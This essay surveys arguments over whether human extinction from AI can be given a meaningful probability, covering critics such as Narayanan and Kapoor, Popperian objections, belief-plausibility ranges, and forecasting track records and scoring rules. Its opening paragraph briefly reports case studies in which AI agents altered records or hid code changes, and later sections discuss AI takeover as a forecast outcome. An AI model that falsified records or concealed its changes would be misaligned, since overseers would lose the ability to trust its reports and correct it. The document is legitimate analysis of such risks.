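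Anthropic describes a set of case studies, in which AI agents altered records or hid changes to code, as a search for "concrete anchor points" for threats that would otherwise stay abstract. Such studies would do more to settle the argument if both sides wrote down beforehand how likely they thought each result was and how much it would change their forecasts. A skeptic who had given the result in the October report a 2% chance, and then left their forecast of catastrophe unchanged, would at least have to explain why being so wrong about what AI does now didn't affect their view of what it might do later.

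## Whether a one-off catastrophe can be given a probability at all

Conservation of expected evidence applies only to people who state a probability. Someone who thinks AI extinction has no probability, or none worth stating, can expect an alarming demonstration next year without having to raise any forecast today. The disputes over past cases and theory were about how to arrive at a probability, but here one side objects to giving one at all.

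Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't object in principle to putting a probability on human extinction from AI, but they think nobody has justified one well enough for a government to act on it. Some followers of the philosopher Karl Popper go further and think such a probability is close to meaningless for any purpose.

### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In outline:

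1. A forecaster can convince a skeptic of a probability in only three known ways: by counting past cases, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by relying on personal judgment.
2. AI extinction has no reference class.
3. Nobody has an adequate theory of it.
4. Judgment with neither past cases nor a theory behind it is a guess.
5. Governments shouldn't make policy on the strength of a guess.

Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers had accidents. They can define "similar" in several ways, but changing the definition might move the estimate by only 20%. For human extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice of past cases comes down to intuition. They don't believe we can use animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

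As an example of calculation from theory, they cite a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts, and the only uncertainty left is which bust it is in.

Asteroid forecasts combine both methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any observed. Suppose each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. If impacts of a certain energy happen once a century, those with a thousand times that energy happen about once every 100,000 years. Researchers can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture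 worldwide.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the probability of an asteroid strike can be calculated only because a strike is a purely physical event. An AI catastrophe would depend on future inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has equations that predict those. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it to the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such a system.

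The remaining basis for a probability is forecasters' judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, a 48-fold range. Their written reasons contained a lot of speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superforecasters' training helps them use evidence but can't make up for a lack of it. They also doubt that a good record on common events shows skill at forecasting rare ones.

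The fourth step is the weakest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, judgments about AI rest on some evidence, though it is poor, and some judgments will be better founded than others. That supports a wide margin of error around any forecast, but it doesn't make all forecasts equally arbitrary.

### What a government may do with a guess

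The fifth step is about politics. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of human extinction from AI as academic work, and think they may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they argue that governments have to justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, many people would lose something valuable because of a speculative danger.

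They worry most about officials who multiply a harm by its probability, because with billions of lives at stake even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures. A country could therefore decide whether to halt AI development based on a number that nobody can defend. They prefer policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, and forecasts people can check, such as those of AI's effects on the labour market.

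One reader asked whether uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which itself compares two probabilities of extinction. The reader also asked why a policy must help if the risk is negligible but need not help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But that is a view about liberty, and someone who accepts everything they say about evidence could still put the burden on the companies building AI.

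Another reader raised a difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor had missed. Policymakers need to know how much difference an action would make. With asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who both say 5% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work. Forecasters could avoid some confusion by giving a separate probability for each policy.

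### The growth of knowledge

Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI risk podcast Doom Debates, called the essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). This seems unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. Three months later, in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), Shapira debated Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who don't agree that people can do this. Both come from machine learning research, and they accept Bayesian methods in statistics but reject them as an account of what to believe.

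Chugg and Masrani follow Popper, who held that people learn by making guesses and trying to refute them, and that evidence never makes a theory probable. They also draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who developed Popper's ideas. When Shapira asked for a P(doom), Chugg said his number would vary wildly from day to day and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani wouldn't say whether the chance of human extinction in the next century was above one in a million.

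One argument against giving a one-off catastrophe a probability is that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge. Popper argued that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020) concludes that forecasts fail when the outcome depends on such discoveries. The return of Halley's comet can be forecast because it will happen whatever we learn about the comet. Malthus's prediction of mass starvation depended on what people would learn about growing food, and Masrani thinks predictions about superintelligent AI depend on future knowledge in the same way.

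But we can have some idea of how likely a discovery is even if we don't know what it will be. An investor can reasonably expect batteries to get cheaper without knowing how engineers will do it. Masrani borrows an example from Toby Ord in which a lift seems dangerous because of a frayed cable, until someone inspects the cable and finds it sound. New knowledge can reduce a probability to almost nothing, as it does here, but the earlier estimate was still useful because it gave people a good reason to take the stairs until the cable was inspected.

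The argument also counts against confident reassurance. In 2020 Masrani wrote that he cared about the risks of unaligned AI and thought people needed to act, because Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and others had successfully criticised his first decision, to do nothing. In the 2024 debate, he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. He rejected numerical degrees of belief both times, so rejecting them doesn't commit anyone to being calm about AI or afraid of it.

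### Degrees of belief in theories

Masrani and Chugg's other main argument starts from Popper's definition of a theory's content as everything that follows from it. The claim that today is Monday and it is raining has more content, and is less probable, than the claim that today is Monday. Scientists want bold theories with a lot of content, such as Einstein's, so Masrani concludes that they want improbable ones and that Bayesians have the aim of science backwards.

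Chugg's example is that engineers rely on general relativity to design satellites, although physicists know that the theory fails at very small scales. A Bayesian should presumably give almost no credence to a theory known to be false in some respect, yet nobody designs a satellite by averaging several theories.

Shapira replied that he would assign a high probability to the prediction that the satellite will work. His reply also applies to AI, because "AI kills everyone by 2100" is an event, and a forecaster wants an accurate probability for it, whether high or low. The argument about content is a reason not to choose theories by their probability, but it doesn't show that events have no probability. Shapira still needs some theory or record as a basis for the probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor see the difficulty there.

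Deutsch objects that the usual definition of probability is circular. It defines probability as the degree of belief a rational person should have, but the reason to have that degree of belief is that people with other degrees would be likely to lose their bets, and "likely" is the word being defined. Bayesians can avoid the circle by appealing to guaranteed losses. Someone who gives 60% to doom and 60% to its absence should be willing to pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if doom happens and another $60 for a bet that returns $100 if it doesn't, and would lose $20 either way. This argument requires only that the two probabilities add up to 100%, so it gives no reason to prefer a P(doom) of 1% to one of 90%.

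Ord lists a one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe beside a tiny figure for volcanoes. Masrani's most practical complaint is that readers will give both numbers the same authority, even though only the volcano figure can be based on a count of past events. He would let people rate the strength of their beliefs from 1 to 10, provided they don't call the rating a probability.

He is right that readers should know which kind of number they are looking at. But he makes such comparisons himself. He accepted Shapira's description of the next century as "solid" rather than "rickety", and agreed that he wouldn't have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis. His judgments about the future change with the evidence much as a probability would, even if they are too vague to calculate with.

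### Why some forecasters give numbers anyway

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, and that numbers let people see how they disagree. In her example, one person puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their extinction forecast to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

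The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand requires a forecast of at least one in 100,000 today, which is ten times the one in a million this person gave. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is a thousandfold. The slip helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had moved from "negligible" to "very unlikely". Still, finding an inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong.

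Hickman also describes the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. In December 2021 a *Foreign Policy* headline called an attack unlikely. In late January President Biden called it a "distinct possibility", and in February Al Jazeera published an article predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. Metaculus users put the probability at 34% in mid-December, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11.

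The numbers were easier to follow than the headlines, but one invasion can't show that 34% was a good estimate. Those forecasters also had a deadline about a year away and many earlier wars to compare it with. Hickman's better argument is that forecasting helps policymakers identify the events that would come before a catastrophe, which she thinks matters more than the exact distribution of P(doom) estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they support forecasts of AI milestones.

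Scott Alexander defends probabilities for unique events more generally in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and even less likely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and percentages can express the difference. Alexander denies that a precise number implies a lot of knowledge. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. Readers can ask separately how much evidence supports a number.

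Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. They might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. An oil trader who uses their numbers on many such questions will do better than one who guesses. Alexander thinks it would be perverse to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment. If critics insist that it isn't a probability, he is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it the same way.

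This is convincing for impeachment because the team has answered many similar questions and seen the results. Alexander then gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy humanity by 2100. He says people should hold such estimates more lightly, but the trader's reason for using the team's number applies to his estimate only if skill on short-run questions carries over to predicting extinction.

### Deciding without an estimate

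People who decline to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. Masrani quotes a story by Alexander in which NASA warns the President that a flying saucer will land within a day. The President rejects every proposal, saying he has no model of alien visits. Alexander says a real President would put the military on alert and not the banana plantations, which implies a judgment that aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

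Masrani denies that decisions imply probabilities. In his account, the President thinks of several options, criticises them with the help of advisers, and picks the one that holds up best. This method can turn up a better option that people weighing a fixed set may overlook. For example, when a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking leave. But he criticises alerting the banana plantations because it would accomplish nothing, and that is a judgment about what the aliens will probably do. If several options survive, he advises continuing until only one is left, but the President has less than a day and may run out of time.

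Still, we can infer much less from a decision than a precise probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. An official who considers only these sums should adopt it if the disaster is more than 0.1% likely. An official who rejects it is acting as if the probability were lower, but doesn't need to have a figure in mind. The official may also have another reason, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of when a state may restrict people.

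Their solution is to look for measures worth taking whatever the probability of catastrophe, so that nobody has to estimate it. But there may be no such option when deciding whether to let companies build superintelligence, because allowing it and forbidding it both carry risks that depend on that probability.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, but he is confident about what to do. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he wrote that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and that AI is about to end that period. He added that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. He called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future,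 and concluded that "we should take the plunge." The philosophy news site Daily Nous (2023) interpreted the post as a call for humility from people who make broad judgments about whether AI is good or bad.

Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument and tested each attempt on an imaginary case in which a hundred-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

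One version of the argument for a low probability starts from the low base rate of things that wipe out humanity. But there is no base rate for visits by alien starships, and for AI each side can choose a reference class that suits it. A second version counts extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and so gives it a 1% chance. But the outcomes needn't be equally likely, and anyone could halve that figure by inventing another hundred harmless reasons for the aliens' visit. The last version gives zero probability to any claim that nobody has proved. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason not to worry about it.

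Alexander's criticism of the second version also counts against his own rule that someone with no information about a claim should give it 50%. If the future is divided into doom and no doom, with equal probability for each, doom gets 50%. If it is divided into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, doom gets two thirds. The problem matters less for AI, because Alexander doesn't think people are completely ignorant about it. He thinks they know that most inventions don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Masrani and Chugg also criticize his use of 50% in their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*.

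The label fits Cowen only in part, since he gave two reasons besides uncertainty. One was that people were right to go ahead with fire, although they couldn't foresee its effects. This argument from a past case works only if AI resembles fire in the relevant way, which someone who stresses radical uncertainty can't simply assume. The other was that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything works, so the longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become. If true, this is a good reason to lower some high forecasts, but Cowen didn't say by how much, and halving a 20% forecast would still leave an alarming 10%.

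### A Bayesian version of the objection

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against precise forecasts of doom without rejecting Bayes' rule. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid strike is canonical because routine observations bear directly on it. The post argues that P(doom) is not canonical, because frameworks that predict doom and frameworks that predict safety fit the history of AI so far about equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, and a person's forecast mostly reflects the framework they started with.

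One reader objected that aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do to it. The reader thought existing knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics could, in principle, settle the question about AI. The author replied that the aliens would agree about the physics, while people arguing about AI disagree about the mechanism.

That is an important difference, but the post assumes, without showing, that the evidence so far fits both kinds of framework equally well. Future evidence may also distinguish between them. In 2023, the median skeptic thought a finding of dangerous autonomous abilities would do so. The post recommends that both sides agree on warning signs they would interpret in the same way, which is close to what Hickman wants from forecasting.

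The post also points out that if doom is defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, nobody could confirm that a loss was permanent, however long they watched, because recovery might always come later. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that people could check, as the tournament's organisers did.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a middle position. Lohn would still let policymakers ask experts for a probability, but he would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. From the answers he calculates a lower figure, called belief, and an upper one, called plausibility.

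He explains them using a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

| Question about the next roll | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (belief) | One face certainly has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | One of the three visible faces has a star | 1/3, or 33% |
| How far could a star still be possible? (plausibility) | One face has a star and three others might | 4/6, or 67% |

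The probability depends on an assumption about the hidden faces. Someone would get one third by assuming that they resemble the visible ones, or 42% by giving each hidden face an even chance of having a star. Belief and plausibility need no such assumption, and the gap between them shows how much the person doesn't know. If someone turned the die over and found stars on two of the hidden faces, the probability, belief and plausibility would all become one half.

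For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 100%. Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

A single probability can hide very different views. Lohn shows that the two camps in the 2023 study, which started at 0.1% and 25%, could in theory have had identical beliefs:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
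|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In these invented figures, the camps agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree on the case against it and on how much they know. Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed on the case for catastrophe too. But nobody asked them the extra questions, so the study can't show how much of their 250-fold gap came from different attitudes to ignorance.

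The distinction matters even more when an analyst combines several experts. Suppose two independent experts say 15% and 20%. If each means that this much evidence points to catastrophe and that they are ignorant about the rest, the combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%, because neither has any evidence against it. If each means that all the remaining evidence points to safety, one standard rule gives a combined figure of only 4.2%. Another rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. (All these calculations assume that the experts have separate evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.)

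Lohn admits the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that belief and plausibility don't always work as lower and upper limits on a probability when experts disagree. He also accepts that both are attempts to quantify the unknowable, so the proposal won't satisfy Masrani. Alexander has less reason to object, since he said people who want to know how much evidence supports a probability should ask.

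Nobody knows how to count what remains unknown about AI, whereas anyone can count the hidden faces of a six-sided die. An expert who reports 99.8% ignorance is therefore making another judgment that others can dispute. High ignorance can also push plausibility close to 100% without any new evidence of danger. Lohn expects that such figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but an official who read them as forecasts would be treating uncertainty as evidence of danger, the reverse of the safe uncertainty fallacy.

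An official also could not use the range to decide whether to buy the $1 billion safety measure. The measure is worth its price if the probability is above 0.1%, and the concerned group's range in the table, 0.05% to 99.85%, includes that threshold. But the official could ask what the experts would need to find out to narrow the range, and whether they could do so before the decision is due.

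## Whether accuracy on settled questions shows which method to trust

Track records seem like a neutral way to compare forecasting methods, because both camps agree that a good method should produce accurate forecasts. The 2022 tournament asked about much nearer events as well as about 2100, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so both superforecasters and experts had skill. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules,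 one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the quarters' forecasts of the dangers up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero. This gives no reason to side with either group, but it doesn't show that both are equally trustworthy about extinction. A few dozen questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which can hide a real correlation.

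These results also compare groups of people, not ways of reasoning. Some experts start from base rates, and some superforecasters find long arguments persuasive. To compare the methods, researchers would have to sort the participants' forecasts by the type of reasoning in the written rationales and score each type separately.

### Where the tournament's forecasters went wrong

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

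| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold level in July 2025. A year later several of them got perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

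The experts thought each of the four outcomes two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would treat the outcomes as independent, and all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models. If they are counted as a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The experts also expected more progress on green technology than the superforecasters did, but here that expectation made them less accurate rather than more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

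### AI forecasts that have resolved since

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

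A later LEAP survey asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, 2026, before the survey had closed.

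The biggest surprise involved the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

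Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, said he had underestimated it too. But most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by then.

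Some people who worry a lot about AI have been wrong in the other direction. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. The respondents did well on technical questions. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven too high on a programming one. They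 expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the real figure. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the technical questions than those who expected it later.

These are different people answering different questions, so the results can't be combined into a ranking. Still, they show fairly consistently that expecting slow progress in AI has made forecasts less accurate.

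### What a record on progress says about danger

Underestimating AI progress counts against one of the inputs to a low P(doom). To see how much, one can split the forecast in two:

P(doom by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(doom by 2100 if powerful AI arrives).

The skeptics in the 2023 study already gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. If they became certain of this outcome and changed nothing else, their 0.12% forecast of catastrophe would rise to 0.13%.

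That understates the effect, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment and more years in which something can go wrong. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, the LEAP experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. If a superforecaster had given 0.38% because he was certain progress would be slow, the same fivefold increase would raise his forecast to about 1.9%. That is still below the AI experts' 3% and far below the concerned group's 20% in 2023.

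The superforecasters have changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. They and the experts both now give an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If the panel agrees by then, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as the experts did. If their forecasts of catastrophe remain far lower than the experts', different expectations about the pace of AI can't be the main reason.

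Forecasts of the second factor, how dangerous powerful AI would be, have hardly any track record. The closest questions in the survey of 421 people, which the AI Digest ran and Epoch AI helped to analyse, were about how OpenAI would rate the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. But respondents expected public concern about technology to be about three times what it turned out to be. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a prediction that an AI incident would cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths that year, and judges it likely false. These few results can't show who is right about AI taking over.

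One of the 2023 study's questions would be more informative. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find dangerous autonomous abilities by the end of 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. If evaluators find them, the result will favour the concerned forecast by 25 to 1. If they don't, it will favour the skeptical forecast by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. The skeptics would therefore have to be right on about a dozen independent questions like this one to make up for being wrong on one.

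### Scoring rules

Comparing forecasters on many questions requires a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. The same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

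Both rules are "proper", which means people get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most when a forecaster dismisses something that then happens. Suppose one person gave an event a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million. If it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. Someone who gave it no chance gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

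### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use these rules to argue that a track record can't be used to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. In a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Both forecasters know the true probabilities. F always reports them. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so he overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000.

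F is the better forecaster, but G's habit affects only one question in a hundred, and even there it rarely hurts his score much. If the one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, his forecast of 1% adds a penalty of about 0.01 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take for F's advantage to show.

| | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
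| F's average advantage on events with a true chance below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| F's average advantage over all questions | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Typical effect of luck on one question | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Forecasts needed from each | about a hundred million | about a trillion |

The effect of luck on an average score shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. Under the logarithmic rule, the luck on one question is about 12,000 times F's average advantage, so it takes about 12,000 squared, or 144 million, forecasts for luck's effect to fall to the size of that advantage. Under the Brier rule the ratio is about 900,000, so it takes close to a trillion forecasts.

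Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect systematic exaggeration of rare dangers from a track record. That goes too far, because much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. If both answer the same questions, a surprise worsens both their scores, and most of the luck cancels out when the scores are compared. About 100,000 questions would then be enough to detect the exaggeration under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%.

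The gap in the 2022 tournament would be even easier to test if suitable questions existed. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent dangers a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 5% chance that none of them happens, and the second's imply a 68% chance, so that result would favour the lower forecasts by about 14 to 1. But nobody has 100 independent dangers that resemble an AI takeover, so the number of forecasts matters less than whether accuracy on other subjects predicts accuracy on this one.

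Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules encourage high forecasts. A forecaster who is unsure of a small probability risks a much larger penalty for going too low than for going too high, and gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the possible values. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be right would report about 1%. But that forecaster should also be willing to bet at 1%, so I don't think the rule has inflated the forecast.

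### Whether skill carries over

Suppose someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections predicts, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor say this shouldn't change anyone's mind, because skill at forecasting elections is irrelevant to aliens. They accept that a good record on AI milestones is a reason to trust someone's later forecasts of them. Extinction has less in common with elections or AI milestones than those have with each other, so the evidence that forecasting skill carries over even between ordinary subjects matters.

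The evidence from settled questions is mixed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Their horizons ranged from hours to years, whereas the tournament's main questions had a 78-year horizon.

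AI seems to be one of the subjects where general forecasting skill helps less. Alexander calls it "a forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well for top forecasters elsewhere have repeatedly led them to underestimate it. A forecaster can also be good at predicting AI technology but worse at predicting its social effects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with what happened. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents. He also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, but neither happened as he described. Whether AI destroys humanity would depend on politics as well as technology, so his good technical record covers only part of the question.

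Forecasts of catastrophe also tend to depend on conditional judgments, such as how likely catastrophe is if powerful AI arrives. Specialised AI forecasting programs now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But Alexander says that AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier on conditional questions. People may not have the same weakness, but the result shows that skill can drop when only the form of the question changes.

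Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so the simple rule of predicting no change did well. Applied to human extinction, the same rule would score perfectly every year until extinction happened. People who expect little change can therefore build an excellent record without learning anything about when a large change is coming.

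Extending recent trends worked best for forecasting AI, but that doesn't settle the argument about method either, because it requires neither a reference class of past catastrophes nor a theory of what AI will want. It also can't be used to forecast extinction, which has no trend to extend. Todd attributes his mistakes partly to doubting that a recent, faster trend would continue, and Nardo credits the successful technical forecasters with taking graphs of such trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo also credits these forecasters with predicting misalignment by conceptual reasoning, but most of the successes he lists are about what AI can do and what it costs to build.

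### Rewarding people for predicting each other

*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes new kinds of tournament meant to keep scoring people on short-term accuracy while also helping to advance long-term debates that stall because nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims. One method is reciprocal scoring, used in the 2022 tournament, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

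The basic method described in Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) assigns people to groups at random and rewards each group for how close its median forecast comes to another group's. If people think careful work brings everyone nearer the truth, and they have no easier way to guess what others will say, their best strategy is to work out the right answer.

This removes the need to wait until 2100. It also solves an incentive problem with forecasts of disaster. An employee who will be paid at the end of the quarter only if the firm survives has an incentive to say that it won't go bankrupt. Likewise, forecasters who can be rewarded only if humanity survives have an incentive to say that it won't go extinct.

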